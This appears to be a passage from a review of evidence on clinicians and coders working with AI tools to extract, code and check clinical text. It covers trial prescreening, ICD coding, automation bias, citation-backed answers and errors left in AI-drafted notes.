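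Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies, cited in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance. However, clinicians working with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than the researchers expected. These teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other.

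An older tool avoided having people review all its output by dividing the cases between software and people. *A Natural Language Processing–Assisted Extraction System for Gleason Scores* (Yu, Le and colleagues, 2021) describes rule-based software that extracts Gleason scores, which grade prostate cancer as the sum of two numbers. The software handled the simple cases and sent a case to a person if the numbers were missing, conflicted between notes or didn't add up, as in "3+4=8". In a sample of 400 scores, it sent 19 to human reviewers, who got none wrong. The software would have got 14 of those 19 wrong.

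The combined system was right 98.7% of the time, compared with 97.5% for people alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Nobody reviewed the other 381 scores, five of which were wrong. Yu and colleagues calculated the reported time of 12.7 seconds per patient, rather than measuring it, by multiplying the 256 seconds a person needed on average by the roughly 5% of cases that went to a person. The complicated cases may well take longer than average.

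### Screening patients for cancer trials

Before a patient can join a cancer trial, staff have to check the patient's record against the trial's entry criteria. In a randomised study, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Emory University compared this "prescreening" with and without neurosymbolic software, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

*Human-AI teams to improve accuracy and timeliness of oncology trial prescreening*, a 2024 conference abstract, describes a study in which two research coordinators read anonymised records of patients with lung or bowel cancer. They coded 13 criteria for each patient, including cancer stage, earlier treatment and biomarkers, which are measurable features of a tumour that can determine which drugs may work. The researchers randomly assigned the coordinators to read blocks of 20 records with or without software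 annotations. Two or three clinicians set the reference answers without knowing which records the coordinators had reviewed with annotations.

The final results appeared in Nature Communications in February 2026. Ravi Parikh, who co-led the study, summarises them in a LinkedIn post that OncoDaily republished (Parikh, in *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility*). The final results differ from the interim ones in an important way.

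| Results | Records | Accuracy with software | Accuracy by hand | Time with software | Time by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim | 74 | 78.7% | 76.7% | 34.1 minutes | 43.9 minutes |
| Final | About 355 | 76% | 71% | About 37 minutes | About 37 minutes |

The interim analysis found a saving of nearly ten minutes but no significant gain in overall accuracy, while the final analysis found a significant gain in accuracy but no time saving. Published summaries disagree partly because some repeat the interim result. For example, *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that the approach matched manual accuracy and took much less time.

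Smaller discrepancies between sources don't affect the conclusion. Biotech Hunter's *Assessing the Performance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Augmented Electronic Health Record* copies the trial's registry entry and lists 355 participants. Massive Bio sells trial-matching software, and its page *Joint Human and AI Teams Bring Real-Time Trial Matching* lists 356 records and accuracies of 76.1% and 71.5%.

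Each record had 13 criteria, so a gain of five percentage points amounts to about two thirds of a criterion per record. Even with the software, the coordinators disagreed with the reference on about three criteria per record. The gain also varied by criterion. For biomarkers, accuracy was 91% with the software and 81% without it. For ECOG performance status, a rating of how far illness limits a patient's daily activities, the coordinators did worse with the software.

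The software alone was only 63.5% accurate in the interim results. Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* reports that it also did worse than people in the final analysis. The coordinators therefore contributed far more here than the clinician did in the ophthalmology study, where the software alone was better than a person.

That may also explain why they saved no time. Parikh suggests that staff spent less time finding information and more time checking the software's work. If the software is wrong on about a third of the criteria, careful checking is sensible. The coordinators also had to give an answer for every criterion, so unlike the reviewers at Mount Sinai, they couldn't pass over an omission.

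Studies of other screening tools have reported large time savings. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* cites a user study in which TrialGPT, a language model system, cut screening time by 42.6%, but cautions that nobody has shown such gains carry over to routine work. According to *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a neurosymbolic system tested on 3,804 patients cut median screening time from about 120 minutes to 30, including clinical review. These systems may have saved time because they needed less checking or because their reviewers did less of it.

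The randomised study relied on two coordinators, whose habits may not be typical, and it used past records, so it couldn't measure whether more patients joined trials. The AI company Mendel.ai funded it, and the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) lists Parikh as having stock in the company, advising it and receiving research funding from it. Winship Cancer Institute states that the company had no role in the study's design, data collection, analysis or interpretation. The study also found that the company's software saved no time, a result that a sponsor is unlikely to have wanted.

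### Choosing diagnosis codes

Hospitals record diagnoses as codes from ICD-10, an international classification, and in Scandinavia part of their funding depends on those codes. Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*, tested a tool called Easy-ICD, which reads a note and suggests five to seven codes. The coder picks one or more, or enters something else. These suggestions are a minimal form of structured output, since each comes from a fixed list.

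Seventeen people enrolled, and the researchers analysed data from 15. Each coded ten long Swedish discharge summaries, averaging 307 words, and then ten short ones, averaging 166. One group used the tool only for the short notes and the other only for the long ones. The researchers estimated that the tool saved a median of 123 seconds on long notes, or 46% of the unaided median. On short notes, coders with the tool were slightly slower, but the difference wasn't significant.

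| Notes | Group | Tool | Median time | Notes coded correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 1 (nine people) | No | 270 seconds | 56 of 90 (62%) |
| Long | 2 (six people) | Yes | 121.5 seconds | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Short | 1 (nine people) | Yes | 119 seconds | 63 of 90 (70%) |
| Short | 2 (six people) | No | 101.5 seconds | 36 of 60 (60%) |

Group 2 was faster both with the tool and without it, possibly because all of the notes were in Swedish and six of the nine people in group 1 were Norwegian, compared with one of the six in group 2. Some of the 46% may therefore be due to differences between the coders rather than to the tool.

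A rough correction is possible by comparing the groups across both sets of notes. The group with the tool took 0.45 times as long as the other group on long notes (121.5 / 270) and 1.17 times as long on short notes (119 / 101.5). If the tool saves the same proportion of time on both, the difference between the groups cancels out in the geometric mean:

√(0.45 × 1.17) ≈ 0.73

That would be a saving of about 27%. But the tool may help more with long notes, as Chomutare and colleagues expected, and this calculation can't separate that effect from a difference between the groups. Fifteen people are too few to settle the question.

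Group differences are less likely to explain the accuracy results, because coders with the tool did better on both sets of notes, whichever group they were in. Overall, they coded 103 of 150 notes correctly with the tool and 92 of 150 without it. The difference was not statistically significant for either set, and one senior coder set the reference codes. By contrast, an earlier Taiwanese tool that Chomutare and colleagues describe raised coders' median F1 from 0.832 to 0.922 but hardly saved any time.

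*Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial, conducted during routine work at a hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. Ten certified coders rotated each week between coding by hand and working with one of three models. They coded 10,688 discharge summaries over 13 weeks in late 2024. The coders knew whether they had AI assistance but not which model provided it. They were faster with every model than by hand.

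How much the models contributed is harder to judge. Coders were significantly faster with HAN, an older neural network and one of the three models, even though it found only about 17% of the correct codes in the trial's records. PubMedGPT-2 saved the most time but found only 42% of the codes, while BioMistral, the most accurate model, found nearly three quarters. If correct suggestions were the main reason for the savings, BioMistral should have saved the most time.

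Timing may be part of the explanation. The share of summaries coded with AI rose from 37% in October to 91% in December, so much of the coding by hand took place early in the trial. If the coders' work became easier over time, or they became quicker for any other reason, the improvement would look like an effect of the models. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't adjust for the week and that changes in workload or staffing may have affected the times.

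They also conclude that the coders were as accurate with AI as without it. However, their accuracy figures describe the models' suggestions, not the codes the staff finally chose in each workflow. The trial is therefore much better evidence about speed than about accuracy.

HAN was also the only one of the three that the researchers describe as explainable, because it highlighted the key terms behind its suggestions. It saved the least time, and coders were less likely to rate it favourably than BioMistral. But HAN was also by far the least accurate, and highlighted terms can't help a coder much if the suggested code is wrong, so these results don't show that highlighting is useless.

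### The comparisons side by side

Another early study in the table, *Development and Evaluation of a Natural Language Processing Annotation Tool* (Noori, Magdamo and colleagues, 2022), describes a tool built to help clinicians decide from a record whether a patient was cognitively impaired. The tool put the most relevant notes first, highlighted key words and showed a predicted class for each passage, but the clinician made the decision about the patient.

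| Study | Who reviewed | What they saw | Comparison | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuse and colleagues | Two residents, a fellow, a medical student | Filled-in fields, quotations, full notes | Same people by hand, mostly on other patients | 3.6 against 9.4 minutes | 89% against 68% |
| Chen and colleagues | Clinicians (number not stated) | Filled-in fields with source snippets | Review by hand, and software alone | 8.8 against 25.2 minutes | 97.1% against 82.3% |
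| Parikh | Two research coordinators | Records with the software's annotations | Randomised blocks, with and without annotations | About 37 minutes both ways | 76% against 71% |
| Chomutare and colleagues | 15 coders | Five to seven suggested codes | Two groups that swapped methods | 46% less on long notes, no significant change on short ones | 67% against 62% (long), 70% against 60% (short), neither significant |
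| Dai and colleagues | Ten certified coders | Suggested codes, with highlighted terms for one model | Weekly rotation | Faster with all three models | No comparison of final codes |
| Noori and colleagues | Clinical experts | Ranked notes, highlighted words, predictions for passages | Review in the ordinary record system | 1.4 minutes less on average | Not measured; agreement 0.89 against 0.80 |
| Yu and colleagues | Two of the study's authors | Complicated cases only | People alone, and software alone | 12.7 against 256 seconds (calculated) | 98.7% against 97.5%, not significant |

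Noori and colleagues report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha. Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy, because two clinicians may agree on the wrong answer if a tool highlights the same sentence for both and hides the same important one. The clinicians in the timed reviews were also authors of the study.

The amount of text to review in the table's studies ranges from a 166-word note, which a coder can read in under a minute, to a set of 279 notes, most of which a reviewer has no time to read. The software saved little or no time on the short notes and a great deal on the long records, as one would expect if it mainly helps reviewers find information. The exception is the cancer-trial study, where records took more than half an hour to review but checking the output seems to have used up whatever time the software saved.

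### Where the gains could come from

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of interpretability. At Mount Sinai, the assisted reviewers used software that found relevant passages, filled in the fields and linked each value to its source. The unaided reviewers had none of this help, so the 21-point difference in accuracy reflects the combined effect of all three features.

A better test would use the same software and the same records to compare four versions of the screen.

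| Version | Fields | Relevant passages |
|---|---|---|
| A | Empty | Not shown |
| B | Empty | Shown |
| C | Filled in | Not shown |
| D | Filled in | Shown |

Neuse and colleagues compared version D with version A. Comparing D with C would show what source links add once the software has filled in the form, and comparing D with B would show what the filled-in values add for a reviewer who already has the evidence. If B did as well as D, a hospital could give its staff a good search tool and leave the fields empty. Staff would then also not be tempted to accept a wrong value.

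Existing studies give some hints about the result. Noori and colleagues' tool was closest to version B, because clinicians still had to reach their own verdict, and it saved time. Easy-ICD was closer to version C, because it added suggested codes to a note the coder already had, and it probably saved time on long notes. So reviewers can apparently work faster even when they don't have both filled-in values and source links. But the studies involved different tasks, people and software, so subtracting one study's result from another's would not give the value of each part.

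The Mount Sinai results also suggest that the benefit comes from easier search, because accuracy hardly changed for facts that were easy to find. If a readable format helped people judge values better, accuracy might have improved there too. This isn't strong evidence, though, because unaided reviewers already did well on those fields and had little room to improve.

Even the four-version test would leave part of the argument for structured output untested. In the existing studies, people produced the same kind of structured answer whether they worked by hand or with software. The coders chose from the same classification, and the coordinators coded the same 13 criteria. Nobody reviewed a free-text summary or a bare score instead. To test whether structure helps, researchers would have to show one model's findings as fields to some reviewers and as a summary to others, then count the errors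 each group left in the record.

Experiments that keep the software's answer fixed and vary only the explanation come closer to isolating the effect of interpretability. Neuse and colleagues have released their software and interface, so another hospital could test source links without great expense by hiding the quotations for half of its patients and comparing how many wrong values its reviewers correct with and without them.

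## Whether reviewers catch the model's mistakes

A quotation next to a wrong value can help or mislead a reviewer. If software attributes the mother's cancer in the invented note to the patient, the full quotation "Mother had breast cancer at 52" shows the error. The shortened quotation "breast cancer at 52" seems to confirm the wrong value and may keep a reviewer from opening the chart.

Accepting the value in the second case would be automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research and describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured this bias in radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust,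 and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Training in AI may not prevent the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free advice or advice with serious errors inserted. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, reports 76% accuracy with the flawed advice and 90% with the error-free advice.

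Ashoo adds that the training made no difference to automation bias. The trial can't show this, because all the physicians had taken the course. It shows that errors still misled trained physicians, but untrained ones might have done worse.

### How much a review can add

Automation bias reduces the share of errors that reviewers repair. Reviewers can also do damage by replacing right answers with wrong ones. If the software gets a share *a* of the fields right, and reviewers repair a share *c* of its errors and spoil a share *f* of its right answers, then

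final accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

If the software gets 900 of a form's 1,000 fields right, and reviewers then fix 60% of the errors but change 2% of the right answers to wrong ones, the form ends up with 882 + 60 = 942 correct fields, or 94.2%.

Review improves the form only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce, which means (1 − *a*)*c* must be greater than *af*. In this example, they have to correct more than 18% of the software's errors. If the software were 98% accurate and reviewers still made 2% of its right answers wrong, they would have to correct more than 98% of its errors, because there would be 49 right answers for every error.

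*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a workshop held by the UK's medicines regulator, where delegates warned that clinicians check less as a product proves reliable.

In Dratsch's study, the suggestions were right for 28 of the last 40 mammograms, or 70%. By the formula, inexperienced radiologists would have scored about 62% on such a set (0.7 × 79.7 + 0.3 × 19.8), which is worse than if they had copied every suggestion. Very experienced radiologists would have scored about 71%.

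Review added much more in the ophthalmology study, where it removed about half of the software's errors.

### Errors that no field displays

Reviewers who see only the extracted values and their quotations will repair almost no omissions. The formula can treat omissions separately by dividing the software's errors into a share *w* of fields with wrong content and a share *o* of fields with omissions:

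final accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + *w* × *c*w + *o* × *c*o

*c*w and *c*o are the shares of wrong values and omissions that reviewers repair. Omissions made up about half of the errors that doctors recorded in the study of MIMIC discharge summaries, so the table uses an assumed 50 wrong values and 50 omissions for the 1,000-field form.

| Reviewer | Wrong values repaired | Omissions repaired | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
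|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| Sees the whole record | 60% | 60% | 2% | 94.2% |
| Sees only extracted values | 60% | 0% | 2% | 91.2% |
| Sees only extracted values and trusts them too much | 20% | 0% | 2% | 89.2% |
| Sees only extracted values and never makes a mistake | 100% | 0% | 0% | 95.0% |

The fourth reviewer leaves the form slightly worse than the software did. The fifth reviews perfectly but still leaves half of the errors in place.

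Omissions are common in structured output as well as in summaries. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026), a language model moved the text of radiology reports into templates. Residents flagged unsupported content in only 11 of 920 reports. Among the 100 lowest-scoring reports, the main error was incomplete transcription in 63, wrong or misplaced content in 29 and invented content in four.

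Clinicians can notice some omissions if they know what the output should contain. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which physicians evaluated 356 notes that an AI scribe had drafted from their own appointments. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians found accidental omissions in 18% of the notes. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 comments from ten physicians on AI summaries of patients' charts. These physicians reported missing information more often than invented content. A coder or research coordinator who has never met the patient would know less about what the output should contain.

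### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

The closest test of source links comes from dermatology. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers a question and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions.

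1. The physician chose an answer without help.
2. CORA's answer appeared with the cited passages.
3. The physician judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, regardless of whether the answer seemed correct.
4. The physician kept or changed the original choice.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When they disagreed with CORA, their response depended heavily on the citations.

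| Situation | What the physician did | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | Changed to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | Kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians who found no support for CORA's wrong answer nearly always rejected it (right-hand column), which strengthens the case for source links. But when a wrong answer seemed to have support, they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases.

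This doesn't prove that the citations changed the physicians' minds. Chanda and colleagues didn't randomly assign supportive citations to some answers and unsupportive ones to others, so a physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously, despite the instruction not to. They also didn't test CORA without citations, so the study can't show whether physicians would have resisted more of its errors if they had seen only the answers.

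The published counts are enough to calculate the terms of the formula. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the physicians did worse with its help than CORA did alone. They reached the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong (*c* = 34%) and gave a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right (*f* = 10%). In 61 of those 67, the physician had started with a wrong answer and didn't change to CORA's. These physicians therefore lost more right answers to distrust than to automation bias.

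Two older experiments examined how explanations affect people's judgments when a model is wrong. In one, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Some saw predictions from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, which made their diagnoses less accurate. Heat maps showing that the model had relied on irrelevant parts of an X-ray did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy. The result fits the objection that explanations of single outputs persuade people without helping them judge those outputs.

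In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked non-medical participants to estimate apartment prices with the help of a simple model. Participants who could see how the model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, possibly because the extra detail overloaded them.

Neither experiment used clinical text or tested source links.

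In a later study, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students to receive correct written explanations, misleading ones or none. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses significantly less accurate, and correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with none. These students were novices making diagnoses, so the result may not apply to checking structured outputs. A student who can't tell whether an explanation is medically sound may still be able to tell that "Mother" doesn't mean the patient.

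For extraction, the effect of quotations probably depends on how often they conflict with the wrong value. Suppose reviewers catch 30% of errors without quotations, 80% when the quotation conflicts with the value, and 10% when it seems to support it. If *p* is the share of errors with a conflicting quotation, quotations help when

0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) > 0.3

which is true if *p* is above 29%. These rates are invented, but the myeloma study gives a rough idea of *p*, since citations failed to fully support 46% of the answers that differed from the experts'. At that level, quotations would raise the share of errors caught from 30% to about 42%. They would also make errors with seemingly good evidence harder to catch than before.

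### Errors that survive a doctor's signature

Free-text drafts provide the best evidence on which mistakes clinicians catch in ordinary documents. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial in a children's emergency department. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents either assembled from standard templates or drafted by a language model for a doctor to edit. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts.

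| Error in the AI drafts | Number | Corrected before signing |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 (82%) |
| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | 22 | 6 (27%) |

Across both kinds, the doctors repaired 24 of 44 errors (55%), but they repaired invented events at about three times the rate of wrong expansions. Doctors who have just treated a child can recognise an invented event. A wrong expansion is harder to notice because it usually reads like normal medical language and the original abbreviation is gone. For example, "PE" can mean "pulmonary embolism" or "physical examination". A source link might help by showing the original abbreviation next to the expanded term, but the trial didn't test one.

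The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts but left 16 wrong expansions uncorrected. A hospital that measured oversight by counting edits would have rated this review highly despite those errors. Evaluators found no seriously consequential discrepancies in the 117 final records, and families understood the documents equally well in both groups.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, a South Korean study, found fewer errors. Its audit of 50 drafts found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians each edited the draft containing the invention, and all but the least experienced removed it. In 21 of 36 cases, the omitted items were also missing from notes the same physicians had written by hand, which suggests that the physicians thought many of those items unimportant.

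Editing may also have removed useful content. According to JUCM, an urgent-care journal, raters scored the unedited drafts 4.34 out of 5 for completeness, the edited notes 4.23, and notes written entirely by hand 4.03. The physicians may have cut details on purpose, so the drop after editing isn't necessarily a mistake, but it is a reason to measure *f*.

Doctors have done worse in artificial tests. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and missed, on average, two thirds of the drafts with errors. Ashoo describes another study in which junior clinicians in simulated encounters detected only 15.8% of the invented content in medical information from GPT-4o. They did no better when the stakes were higher.

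Biro and colleagues' results also suggest that omissions aren't always harder to catch than factual errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians in the Biro study caught roughly a quarter to a third of each. But checking a short reply to a patient against the question is very different from finding a missing family history in a record of several hundred notes.

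### One AI scribe note in three

Fox and colleagues measured how many errors AI scribes leave for clinicians to find. Three commercial products generated 565 notes from the same 142 consultations. The consultations came from recordings with actors playing patients, an American set of clinic encounters, and scripts the researchers wrote. None involved a real patient whose notes a clinician was about to sign.

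1. A language model went through every note 12 times, looking for a different kind of error in 11 of the passes and for anything else in the twelfth. It proposed 13,678 possible errors.
2. The model discarded those it considered unimportant, which left 5,898.
3. Two models from different companies compared each remaining candidate with the full transcript, under instructions to reject it if they reasonably could. A third model settled disagreements.
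4. The process confirmed 618 errors, in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%).

In one telephone consultation, the clinician said an examination wasn't possible, but the note described one. Another note recorded an aspirin allergy although the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible. That entry could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from a patient with chest pain who needs it. Some errors might not occur in a hospital where the scribe has access to the patient's record. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%.

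The one-in-three figure also depends on the reviewing models' instructions. On a sample of the candidate errors, the models confirmed 9.3% under strict instructions and 79.0% under lenient ones. The share of notes with at least one error ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the standard. Omissions made up 23% of the confirmed errors, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier human audits, but the strict process rejected omissions far more often than fabrications.

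Fox and colleagues didn't test whether a clinician signing these notes would have caught the errors, but their attempt to validate the results offers a hint about automation bias. A physician on the research team and an independent clinician reviewed separate samples of confirmed errors mixed with candidates the models had rejected. The physician accepted 29 of 30 items as genuine errors, and the independent clinician accepted all 16, including every rejected candidate. The researchers admit they can't tell whether nearly all the items were genuine errors or whether clinicians asked to check a machine's flags tend to agree with them.

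These studies can't show whether structured output would have been safer than free text, because none presented the same errors in both forms. An "examination performed" field linked to the transcript might have revealed that no examination took place. It might also have repeated the error by showing "yes" next to a quotation in which the patient only described a rash.

### When checking is cheaper than starting again

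Defenders of explanations reply that people rely too much on software when checking it takes nearly as much effort as doing the task themselves. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to follow, because checking the AI's route then took much less work than solving the maze.

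Source links can reduce the work much more than that. At 250 words a minute, a nurse can read a 20-word quotation in about five seconds, but would need more than four and a half hours to read a typical Mount Sinai record from start to finish. This reply therefore works well for extraction, at least for values that the software has returned. Confirming that a blank field should be blank could still take hours.

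Checking also takes more work as the output requires more interpretation. Ashoo divides checking an AI answer into three steps: whether the source contains what the answer attributes to it, whether the AI has understood the source correctly, and whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence. A quotation makes the first step easy. The reviewer needs to do little more to check "Mother had breast cancer", but checking a claim that a patient's cancer has stopped responding to treatment may require comparing several scans and treatment dates, which is most of the original task.

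Making outputs easier to check doesn't guarantee a faster or better review. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians answered questions about patients with and without AI summaries designed for verification. The summaries didn't save a statistically significant amount of time. The physicians' comments suggested that even small apparent inaccuracies led some of them to ignore the summaries altogether. Yet all of them said they would probably use the tool, and 87.5% said it would make them faster, so clinicians' opinions of a tool are a poor substitute for measuring its effect.

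### Sending reviewers back to the record

Another reply is that an interface can make people think before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several ways of doing this, such as asking people to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. These measures reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked them less. The task was choosing ingredients for meals, and the participants weren't clinicians.

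The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also had to answer first, and they had to judge each citation before making a final choice. Neither requirement protected them when a wrong answer seemed well supported. The study had no group without these requirements, so they may still have prevented some mistakes.

For clinical text, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested software that flags specific sentences for people reviewing a language model's summary. Red flags mark sentences in the summary that the source may not support. Blue flags mark sentences in the source that seem important and may be missing from the summary, so they direct reviewers to omissions, which source links can't do.

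Three clinicians each reviewed 25 documents, randomly assigned to appear with or without flags. They marked important missing content and then edited the summary.

| Measure | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions marked by the clinician or flagged by the software | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Omissions marked by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Unsupported sentences removed or rewritten | 47% | 56% |
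| Time per review | 11.4 minutes | 11.3 minutes |

The rise to 79.0% is the study's main result, but that figure includes every omission the software flagged, even those the clinician ignored. The clinicians' own detection rose by about ten points, which could be due to chance. In an automated check of 70 edited summaries, editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 points whether or not the clinician had seen flags. The flags may therefore have helped clinicians notice missing content without making the finished summaries more complete.

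The clinicians were also co-authors of the study, and most of the flags they saw were false alarms. Only 17.7% of the omission flags matched an omission on the reference list, which another language model had compiled. The clinicians' own marks matched it even less often (15.2%), so the list may have differed from the clinicians' view of what was important.

Requiring software to miss fewer omissions gives reviewers more text to read. Bedi and colleagues set their software to leave, on average, no more than 15% of omissions unflagged. It flagged about a quarter of the source sentences for chest X-ray summaries, 62% for summaries of hospital stays, and 66% for discharge summaries based on a private set of records. Having to read two thirds of a long record removes much of the benefit of a summary.

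Showing only the most likely omissions reduces this burden. *OmitEHR* (2026) ranks candidate omissions, and two clinicians reviewed the top ten for each of 25 AI-written accounts of hospital stays. At least one clinician considered 141 of the 250 candidates clinically meaningful, a far higher share than that of correct flags in *CARE*, although the studies judged correctness differently. Only 71 were considered meaningful by both. If two clinicians disagree that often about what counts as an omission, any measured rate of repaired omissions will depend on which clinicians judge them.

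A schema may make it simpler to look for omissions, because it can replace "Is anything missing?" with a list of specific questions. Fox and colleagues found that this change helps language models. Models that read a transcript and a note could usually tell when someone had added or altered a fact, but did little better than chance when someone had removed one. The researchers attribute this to omissions leaving no text to point at. When they had a model list the facts in the transcript and check the note for each one, it flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete notes. A single prompt with the same approach flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively.

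Most omissions still went undetected, and the experiment tested models rather than clinicians. But a reviewer could use a form in the same way, by checking the record for the information missing from each blank field. That would work for facts that have their own field, such as family history, but not for facts outside the schema.

Hospitals might also ask reviewers to concentrate on the fields where software makes the most mistakes. *EndoExtract* (2026) describes an interface for endometriosis ultrasound reports that directs reviewers to fields requiring interpretation and highlights the supporting text. False reassurance was a main concern in workshops on the design, because the cues that speed up a review could also encourage people to skim important fields. The researchers haven't measured how often this happens.

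## Whether clinicians can correct the system

Suppose the software reads "Patient denies a lump in the left breast" in the invented note and marks the lump as present. A reviewer who spots a mistake like this can fix that one record, change the instructions that produced the mistake, or send the correction back as training data.

| Correction | With readable rules | With an opaque model |
|---|---|---|
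| Fix this record | Change "present" to "denied" | The same, if the model fills in fields |
| Change the instructions | Edit the rule for "denies" | Reword a language model's prompt; older neural models have no instructions to edit |
| Send back the correction | A person or program uses the example to improve the rule | Retrain the model with the corrected example |

To correct a single record, a clinician needs readable output but does not need a readable model. Readable rules could make it easier to prevent the same mistake in later records.

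### Fixing one record

People can only make the corrections that the interface allows. In *Combining human and machine intelligence for clinical trial eligibility querying*, Fang, Idnay and colleagues (2022) tested software that turns a trial's written entry criteria into a database search and lets users add, change and delete items. Ten research coordinators each edited its output for two Alzheimer's trials. They made an average of 9.9 changes per trial, including 5.35 deletions of a medical concept but only 1.80 additions.

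Many deletions removed concepts that were too vague to search for. Adding a concept took more knowledge than deleting one, because the coordinator had to find the matching standard term. The search function for finding these terms received the lowest satisfaction score of any feature (3.6 out of 5). Experienced coordinators made more changes than novices, who may have left more errors in place. The study didn't measure whether the edited searches were more accurate. The edits didn't change the software, so it could make the same mistakes on the next trial.

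Sometimes the record lacks a fact the software needs, and a clinician has to supply it. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* (Kern, 2026) describes a system that screens patients for a cancer trial and requests such facts by email.

1. A language model extracts seven facts from a description of the patient: age, diagnosis, ECOG performance status and four blood results.
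2. A rule engine, which is ordinary code with fixed limits for each fact, classifies the patient as eligible, not eligible or ambiguous.
3. If a fact is missing or unclear, the system emails the trial's investigator to ask for it.
4. The language model decides whether the reply contains usable information and, if so, turns it into data.
5. The rule engine classifies the patient again, and the investigator approves the result.

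For example, if the description says that a patient is active but gives no ECOG score, the investigator could reply "ECOG 1", and the patient might become eligible. The investigator doesn't need to know how the model or the rules work.

Kern tested the system on 90 synthetic patients, each described in two or three sentences, and it classified all of them correctly. The test of the email replies covered only six patients, with Kern playing the investigator. For four patients, Kern supplied the missing facts, and the system reclassified them as eligible. For the other two, Kern replied that the information was unavailable, and they stayed ambiguous. Busy investigators may answer late or unclearly. The system never writes to the health record, so the same facts will still be missing for any other program that reads it.

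### Narrowing a negation rule

To prevent a mistake in later notes, someone has to change what caused it. Suppose a rule treats "denies" as negating every finding in the rest of the sentence. The rule handles the invented note correctly but wrongly negates the pain in "Patient denies a lump in the left breast and has noticed pain in the right". A nurse who can read the rule can see why. One possible repair limits the negation to the next five words, and another ends it at "has".

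| Sentence | Rest of sentence | Next five words | Ends at "has" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient denies a lump in the left breast. | Right | Right | Right |
| Patient denies a lump in the left breast and has noticed pain in the right. | Wrong: pain denied | Right | Right |
| Patient denies lumps, nipple discharge, skin changes or breast pain. | Right | Wrong: pain present | Right |
| Patient denies that she has breast pain. | Right | Right | Wrong: pain present |

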